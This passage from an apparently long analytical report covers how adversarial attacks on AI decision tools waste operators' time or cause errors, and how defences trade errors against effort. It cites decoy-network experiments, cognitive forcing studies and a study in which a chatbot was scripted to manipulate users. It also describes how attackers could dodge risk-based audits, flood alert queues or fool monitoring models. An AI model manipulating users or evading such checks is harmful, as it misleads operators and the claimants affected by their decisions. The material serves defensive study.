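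If 300 of the 900 took 4 minutes, 300 took 8 and 300 took 12, the mean clean time for the unknown 600 is between 6 minutes (the fastest 600) and 10 minutes (the slowest 600). If correct decisions under attack take 9 minutes on average, the attack might have saved up to a minute per decision or added up to three. Comparing all correct decisions would give a misleadingly precise increase of one minute.

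The assumption can also be false. In the signal detection example, the reassuring summaries prevented some wrong decisions by stopping analysts from passing on some harmless alerts.

Matching could narrow the range by comparing cases of similar difficulty handled by operators with similar experience. Zehavi and Nevo (2021), in *Matching methods for truncation by death problems*, apply matching to the medical version of the problem. Matching works only if researchers have measured the characteristics that affect both time and correctness. An unrecorded difference, such as how tired an operator was, could still distort the result.

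Reporting the time for all decisions requires none of these assumptions. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, and the total includes time spent on decisions that turn out wrong, which Clouse's definition leaves out. But this measure doesn't isolate distraction, and it can make a harmful attack look helpful. If the operator in the example had accepted the false output in case 2 after one minute, the mean time for all decisions would have fallen from 6 minutes to 2. Reports of the time therefore have to include the number of errors.

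### Trading speed for accuracy

Operators can often choose whether an attack makes them slower or less accurate. A benefits office that tells its staff to keep up their usual pace might make 20 extra errors under an attack and lose no time. If it tells them to check everything, the same attack might cause 5 extra errors and take 40 extra hours. An experiment's instructions, deadlines and rewards affect this choice, so they should resemble those of the real job.

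Researchers can also set several time limits at random and plot accuracy against time for the clean and attacked conditions. The vertical gap between the two curves is the accuracy lost at a given time limit, and the horizontal gap is the extra time needed to reach a given accuracy.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) estimates a horizontal gap without setting time limits. It reports on tests of a Microsoft Copilot agent that helps administrators with sign-in rules. The calculation has three steps, shown here for an attack:

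1. Fit a straight line to the clean group's times and accuracy scores: T = α + βA.
2. Use the line to predict how long the clean group would need to reach the attacked group's average accuracy.
3. Subtract this prediction from the attacked group's average time.

Suppose the clean group averages 10 minutes per case at 90% accuracy, and each percentage-point drop in accuracy goes with 0.2 fewer minutes per case. We would then expect that group to average 8 minutes at 80% accuracy. If the attacked group averages 11 minutes at 80% accuracy, the attack adds three minutes per case at equal accuracy, even though the two groups' average times differ by only one minute.

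A single regression of time on condition and accuracy would be simpler, but the Copilot paper avoids it because such a regression assumes that extra time improves accuracy equally in both groups. An attack could easily break that assumption. For example, a radiologist may find a cancer by studying a genuine scan for longer, but may gain nothing from spending more time on a scan from which an attacker has removed the cancer.

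The three-step method has problems too. The line describes differences between people, and the most skilled may be both fast and accurate. The line could then slope the wrong way, implying that people need less time to be more accurate. Random time limits would give stronger evidence. The paper also estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling only the control group, which ignores chance variation in the other group's average and probably makes the interval too narrow.

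### Putting errors and hours on one scale

To compare an attack that causes errors with one that wastes time, an organisation can give each a price:

extra loss = extra errors × cost per error + extra hours × cost per hour

Suppose attack A causes 6 extra errors per 1,000 cases and no delay, while attack B causes no errors but adds 50 hours of work per 1,000 cases. An hour of work costs $100.

| Cost of one error | Loss from attack A | Loss from attack B |
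|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| $833 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $500 | $3,000 | $5,000 |

Attack A is worse if an error costs more than about $833, and attack B is worse if it costs less. To rank the two, the office only has to decide whether preventing one error is worth more than about 8 hours and 20 minutes of staff time (50 hours divided by 6).

The break-even price is only as reliable as the measurements used to calculate it. Errors are usually rare, so the estimate of how many an attack adds is uncertain. If the 95% confidence interval for attack A ran from 1 to 11 extra errors, the break-even price could be anywhere from about $455 to $5,000, even if the 50 hours were exact.

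The price of an hour also varies with workload. The wage may be a fair price on a quiet day, when staff would otherwise have had little to do, but when a team is close to its limit, extra work also delays other cases. If the delays from attack B caused two wrong decisions on other cases, its loss would include two errors as well as the 50 hours, and the break-even price would rise to $1,250. An office that has already raised its price per hour to allow for those errors shouldn't count them again.

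The ranking can change depending on who decides how much weight to give errors and wasted effort. If a benefits office counts only its own expenses, wrongly rejecting a valid claim could look like a saving, even though the claimant might lose their home. Staff, claimants and taxpayers would all have reasons to choose different weights, and the experiment can't determine which to use. For a public office, it seems fairer for a body that answers to the public to set the weights, after hearing from claimants.

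Rubin makes a related point about combining survival and quality of life in one score. He notes that a weak 90-year-old might prefer a low quality of life to death, while an Olympic athlete might not. In one version of his drug example, the four groups of patients are the same size, and counting death as a quality of life of zero makes the drug's average effect zero. That average hides the 200-point gain among patients who would survive either way. Rubin objects that such a result "conflates facts with value judgments".

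A joint loss is still useful for choosing between options, but reports should list the errors and hours beside it. At $833 an error, attacks A and B have the same loss, but one causes six wrong decisions and the other takes up more than a week of one person's work. Listing both also lets readers substitute their own prices.

### An experiment with decoys

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that measured wasted effort among penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their networks and report weaknesses. Each participant attacked a copy of a simulated company network with 50 real computers. Some copies also had 50 decoys, which looked like real computers in a scan but couldn't be broken into. Some participants with decoys and some without read a warning that there might be deception on the network.

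Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed a full day's work by 123 of the 139 participants. The researchers recorded keystrokes, network traffic, screens, and self-reports. The table includes results for EternalBlue, the participants' most common choice of attack, which exploits a known flaw in Windows.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
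|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Mean number of successful break-ins reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue success messages on screen | 235 | 95 | 93 | 107 |
| EternalBlue failure messages on screen | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |
| Participants seen copying valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Participants with decoys reported significantly fewer successful break-ins than those without. The size of the difference is less clear, because the paper gives a combined mean of 1.4 for the two decoy groups, which is lower than either group's mean. The difference in the number of valuable files copied was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The warning had no significant effect by itself, although some participants without decoys blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist.

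The failure messages come closest to a direct count of wasted attempts. Participants who had decoys but no warning produced nearly three times as many as any other group, perhaps because they kept retrying attacks that could never work. But these messages came from only 16 people, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

When decoys were present, 52% of the commands that named a particular computer named a decoy. Half of the computers were decoys, so someone choosing at random would have done about the same. The figure mainly suggests that participants couldn't tell decoys from real machines. In an earlier case study that Ferguson-Walter describes, decoys made up only 19% of the machines but received 83% of the break-in attempts, though the study had just one team of three people.

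Decoys also received 35% of the network packets that participants sent. Packet counts are a weaker measure of human effort, because one short command can start a scan that sends thousands of packets.

Keystroke counts can easily mislead as a measure of effort. Participants typed about 8,700 keys on average with decoys and 10,600 without. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues treat the lower count as a sign of slower progress rather than evidence that the decoys made the work easier, though they note that keystrokes leave out time spent thinking.

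The warning led some participants to waste effort looking for the deception. One wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". Among participants with decoys, those who read the warning aimed a common attack tool at 3.4 decoys on average, compared with 1.7 for those who didn't read it.

The study also collected ratings of confusion, self-doubt, confidence, surprise and frustration at the end of each day, and used a wristband to record heart rate and skin conductance. Participants with decoys reported significantly more confusion. The 2019 paper left the analysis of the physiological signals for later. The design included a second day, when the participants who had worked with decoys attacked a network without them. A similar second day in an experiment on decision-support tools could show whether operators keep double-checking outputs after an attack has ended.

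Adding 50 decoys doubled the number of computers to investigate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of deception from that of a larger network. The researchers added decoys because organisations would use them that way, though they had considered replacing 25 real machines instead. A study of false alerts would face the same choice. Adding 8 false alerts to a queue of 50 measures all the extra work they create for the team. Replacing 8 of the 50 keeps the number of alerts the same and shows whether false ones take longer to handle.

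The participants also had no fixed goal, which made their success hard to score. Ferguson-Walter later concluded that the task was too open-ended. Without correct answers set in advance, the study can't distinguish distraction from effort that ended in a wrong decision.

The decoys were not outputs of a machine-learning model, and the people they deceived were playing the attackers, so the results can't show how much time a security analyst or doctor would lose to a manipulated tool. Researchers could still reuse the method of logging each action with its target. In a study of false alerts, they could use such a log to count the searches, phone calls and minutes that analysts spent on each planted alert.

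## How defences trade errors against effort

Most defences against influence attacks make somebody do more work. Operators who check every output make fewer wrong decisions, but checking uses up the time that a distraction attack is meant to waste. A defence can therefore do more harm than the attack it prevents, so the extra-loss formula should also include the errors the defence causes and the hours it takes.

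On a busy team, even a short check can delay alerts by much longer than the check itself takes. In the single-person queue with 50 alerts an hour and capacity for 60, adding six seconds to each alert raises the mean time from arrival to completion from 6 minutes to 13, without any attack.

### The price of a catch

Suppose the benefits office introduces a 3-minute check that compares the tool's output with the claimant's original documents. The check catches 80% of false outputs and never rejects a true one. If an attacker falsifies a share r of the outputs, then

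minutes per catch = 3 / (0.8 × r)

At an attack rate of 5%, each catch costs 75 minutes. At 0.1%, it costs 3,750 minutes, or 62.5 hours.

A catch doesn't always prevent a wrong decision. Without the check, the staff err on 64% of attacked claims. After a catch they decide alone and err on 10%, so each catch prevents 0.54 errors on average. Preventing one error therefore takes about 2 hours 19 minutes at the higher attack rate and 116 hours at the lower one. If an hour costs $100, the check saves money only when an error costs more than about $230 at the higher rate or $11,600 at the lower one.

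An office usually doesn't know its attack rate. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) recommends auditing a random sample of predictions, which gives a probable upper limit on that rate. If 300 randomly chosen claims all pass the 3-minute check, which takes 15 hours in total, the office can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.2%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,740 claims to be checked and all pass, which would take 187 hours.

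### Which claims to check

The table compares four policies for 1,000 claims with 50 false outputs. It assumes that half of the false outputs start among the 100 riskiest claims, such as those with the largest payments. The attacker then learns the policy and moves all 50 to claims that look low-risk.

| Claims checked | Hours | Caught at first | Caught after the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
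| All 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 40 or fewer |
| Random 100 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Riskiest 100 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Riskiest 80, plus random 20 of the rest | 5 | about 17 | about 1 |

If the office checks everything, an attacker who wants wrong decisions has to find false outputs that pass the check. But an attacker who only wants to waste time has already succeeded, because the staff keep spending 50 hours per 1,000 claims even if the attack stops. A believable rumour of an attack might be enough to make the office check everything.

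Random checks take the same 75 minutes per catch as universal checks, but the attacker can't avoid them by choosing different claims. They work better against repeated fraud than against a single attempt. Each false output has an 8% chance of being caught, so a fraudster who needs 20 of them has an 81% chance of having at least one caught.

Risk-based checks take only 15 minutes per false output caught until the attacker adapts. A fraudster could split one large claim into several small ones, or make harmless claims look risky so that staff check those instead. Adding 20 random checks gives the office a nearly 60% chance of catching at least one false output after the attacker has moved them all outside the risk-based checks.

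Other defences change the model, the screen or the way the team works. Few have faced a test with people and deliberate manipulation:

| Defence | Basis for judging it |
|---|---|
| Warnings during a conversation | Experiment with people and scripted manipulation |
| Accuracy ratings from other models | Experiment with people and planted errors |
| Prompts to think | Experiments with people and ordinary AI errors |
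| Models that are harder to fool | Tests on models, without operators |
| Limits on alerts | Recorded flood, without analysts |
| Second readers, reserved staff | Calculations below |
| Known-answer tests, workload monitoring, extra protection for some tasks, shared indicators | Proposals |

### Robust models or safer systems

A robust model is one that attackers can't easily fool. According to Raff and colleagues, training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary model, and the result is usually less accurate on normal inputs. They offer a break-even rule for the loss of accuracy. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If all errors cost the same, robustness is worth having when

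z < pA

The rule assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is equally accurate on attacked and unattacked inputs. It also ignores the cost of training. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate on unattacked inputs and 1% of inputs are attacked, z must be below 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

The answer changes a great deal if attacks cause more expensive errors. When an error from an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the same equation gives

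z < kpA / (1 − p + kp)

If k is 10, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 points and still be worth having. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudulent borrower moves the money to a country that won't return it.

They nevertheless advise most companies to start with the system around the model. A service can make users register before they submit inputs, add rules written by people, or retrain the model regularly so that attacks built for the old version stop working. It can also cryptographically sign each training example and its label, which reveals later changes to either. In one of their cases, a Chinese government tax office used facial recognition to validate invoices, and fraudsters obtained $77 million with stolen photos and deepfakes. Registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys would have made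 this much harder, however good the face model was.

Attacks also tend to work less well outside the laboratory. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. Musaffar and colleagues believe that limitations make their own attack on trivia teams largely ineffective in the real world.

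But Raff and colleagues also give reasons not to rely on the surrounding system alone. In one case, researchers worked out which strings of text made the model in Cylance, an antivirus product, treat a file as harmless, then added them to malware. Anyone could buy the product and study it at home, so a robust model was one of the few workable defences. Raff and colleagues also recommend work on robustness for governments, banks and companies whose models other companies build on. They expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest way into a system if companies improve only their ordinary security.

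Raff and colleagues seem too optimistic about poisoning. They rate it as unrealistic for attackers without full knowledge, but the NIST taxonomy lists real attempts against Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal. Both attempts depended on retraining, which Raff and colleagues recommend as a defence against evasion.

The break-even rule also leaves out how often operators accept false outputs. A successful influence attack may look like an ordinary human mistake, so a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

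Neither approach covers every attack. Making the model harder to fool wouldn't stop the explanation attacks that Fan and colleagues describe, because they leave the model's answers unchanged. Comparing the text on the screen with the model's output would expose someone who rewrites explanations between the model and the screen, but not someone who changes the template that shapes them.

For most offices, the inexpensive system-level measures seem the better place to start. There is a strong case for a robust model when attacks are frequent or the errors they cause are very harmful.

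### Prompts to think

Another approach is to make operators think before they accept an output. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this, known as cognitive forcing functions. Participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.

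| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice followed | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people without AI still did much better on questions where the advice was wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without prompts, which implies that prompts lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%. If this gap is real, prompts improve overall accuracy only when more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong. If attacks made 5% of the advice wrong and the rest was right, prompts would lower overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points. These estimates are rough because each overall average has a standard error of two points.

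Buçinca and colleagues don't list time among their measures, but the 30-second wait alone would add more than eight hours per 1,000 claims. Participants also found the systems with prompts more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can increase mental load and reduce performance. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies found prompts could make automation bias worse.

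Time pressure makes it harder to choose whether to show advice first. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by solving logic puzzles. In their second experiment, with 316 participants, people under time pressure worked faster when the advice came first, but also relied on it too much. Many false alerts could create the same pressure, which would give a team more reason to show advice first while also making it more dangerous to do so.

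Swaroop and colleagues suggest adapting the type of help to the person and the task's difficulty. An attacker could exploit this by making a difficult case look easy, so that the operator gets quick advice and no prompt.

None of these experiments included an attacker. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test. In it, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them. For example, the chatbot enthusiastically recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. A separate model monitored the conversation and, in some groups, an animated dog barked when the model detected manipulation.

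Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions when they saw no warning, 53.7% when they could dismiss the warning, and 63.0% when they had to write a reply to each warning. The last figure didn't differ significantly from either of the others. Briefing people beforehand didn't significantly reduce compliance. Requiring a reply therefore added work without a clear benefit, although with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

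Most participants didn't consciously notice the manipulation, and 80% never flagged a manipulative message. Asking operators whether they noticed anything odd is therefore a poor way to judge a warning system. Following a suggestion isn't always a mistake, especially in holiday planning. In a workplace, an attacker might try to fool the monitoring model too, or trigger it so often that people ignore it.

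### Second readers

A second reader can catch the first reader's mistakes, but only if the same attack doesn't mislead both. Suppose a second reader decides all 1,000 claims without seeing the tool's output, taking 6 minutes per claim and getting 10% wrong. The first reader alone is wrong on 32 of the 50 attacked claims. If the two readers' errors are independent, both would be wrong on about 3.

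This would take 100 hours, and the office would still have to settle about 133 disagreements. The second reader would be wrong in most of these. If the second reader also saw the false outputs and was just as easily misled, both readers would be wrong on about 20 attacked claims.

Second readers help even less when the attacker changes the evidence. Radiologists in the *CT-GAN* experiment judged 94% of patients with digitally removed cancers to be healthy. Two independent readers with that error rate would both be wrong 88% of the time. Real readers would probably both be wrong more often than that, because they would see the same altered scan.

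### Alert limits and reserved staff

Grouping similar alerts can save a lot of time. If a laptop triggers the same rule 80 times, an analyst can open one alert and dismiss the other 79 with it. An attacker could respond by spreading the false alarms over 80 laptops. More dangerously, they could launch the real attack from the first laptop, so that its alert is dismissed with the group. Tedesco and Aickelin designed their automatic limit to avoid this.

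Reserving staff for urgent cases can leave too few to handle routine ones. Suppose five analysts can each clear 12 alerts an hour. They normally receive 45 routine alerts and 5 urgent ones an hour, and an attacker adds 8 false routine alerts an hour. An analyst who handles only urgent alerts would finish each about 9 minutes after it arrives, but would be idle more than half the time. The other four would receive 53 alerts an hour and could clear only 48.

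If all five analysts instead take urgent alerts first, they finish these in about 6 minutes and can keep up with the rest. If the attacker marks the 8 false alerts as urgent, the reserved analyst would receive 13 urgent alerts an hour and fall behind, while the shared team would still finish urgent alerts in about 6 minutes.

### Protecting selected tasks and sharing warnings

Lu and colleagues found that errors on easy-looking tasks reduced reliance most, so they proposed extra protection for tasks on which people feel confident. Defenders could make the model more robust on those tasks or add honeypots, decoy tasks that reveal an attacker who tampers with them. This would mainly protect trust in the tool, since a fraudster who wants staff to accept a false output would probably choose a claim that staff find hard to judge.

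Clouse's poster proposed sharing indicators that identify malicious actors. If one benefits office reported a bank account used for fraud, others could block it automatically with almost no staff time. But the fraudster could open another account, or put an honest person's details on false claims to get that person blocked.

### Monitoring the operators

Tag and colleagues, who proposed dual denial of decision attacks, suggest testing operators with "golden questions", cases whose correct answers the organisation already knows. A drop in an operator's score could reveal fatigue or an attack.

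Small tests give unreliable warnings. Suppose each employee gets 20 test claims, normally decides 95% correctly, and triggers an alarm after three mistakes. About 7% of unaffected employees would trigger it by chance. If an attack reduced employees' accuracy to 85%, the alarm would miss about 40% of those affected.

If every test claim comes with a true output, the test can't measure how often staff accept false ones. Including false outputs would solve this, but staff who discovered them might lose trust in the tool. An attacker who targets only a few real claims wouldn't affect the test scores.

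Tag and colleagues also propose using wearable and environmental sensors to monitor mental load, attention and stress. When an operator is overloaded, the system could hold back interruptions or provide more AI support. More AI support would be a bad response if the attacker had manipulated the AI's output. Holding back interruptions seems safer, provided urgent alerts still get through.

They acknowledge that this reverses the usual arrangement, because the AI would monitor the person who is supposed to supervise it. The loss of privacy could be serious. Heart-rate data can reveal illness as well as stress, and a manager could use test scores to discipline staff for mistakes that an attacker caused. Staff who feared this might hide their doubts or avoid asking colleagues for help, which would make attacks harder to notice.

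An office could learn much of what it needs from queue length and a whole team's average time per claim, without body sensors. If it does test individuals, it could keep the results out of performance reviews and delete them soon afterwards. Deleting them also protects the office, because an attacker who stole detailed fatigue records would know when each person was easiest to mislead.
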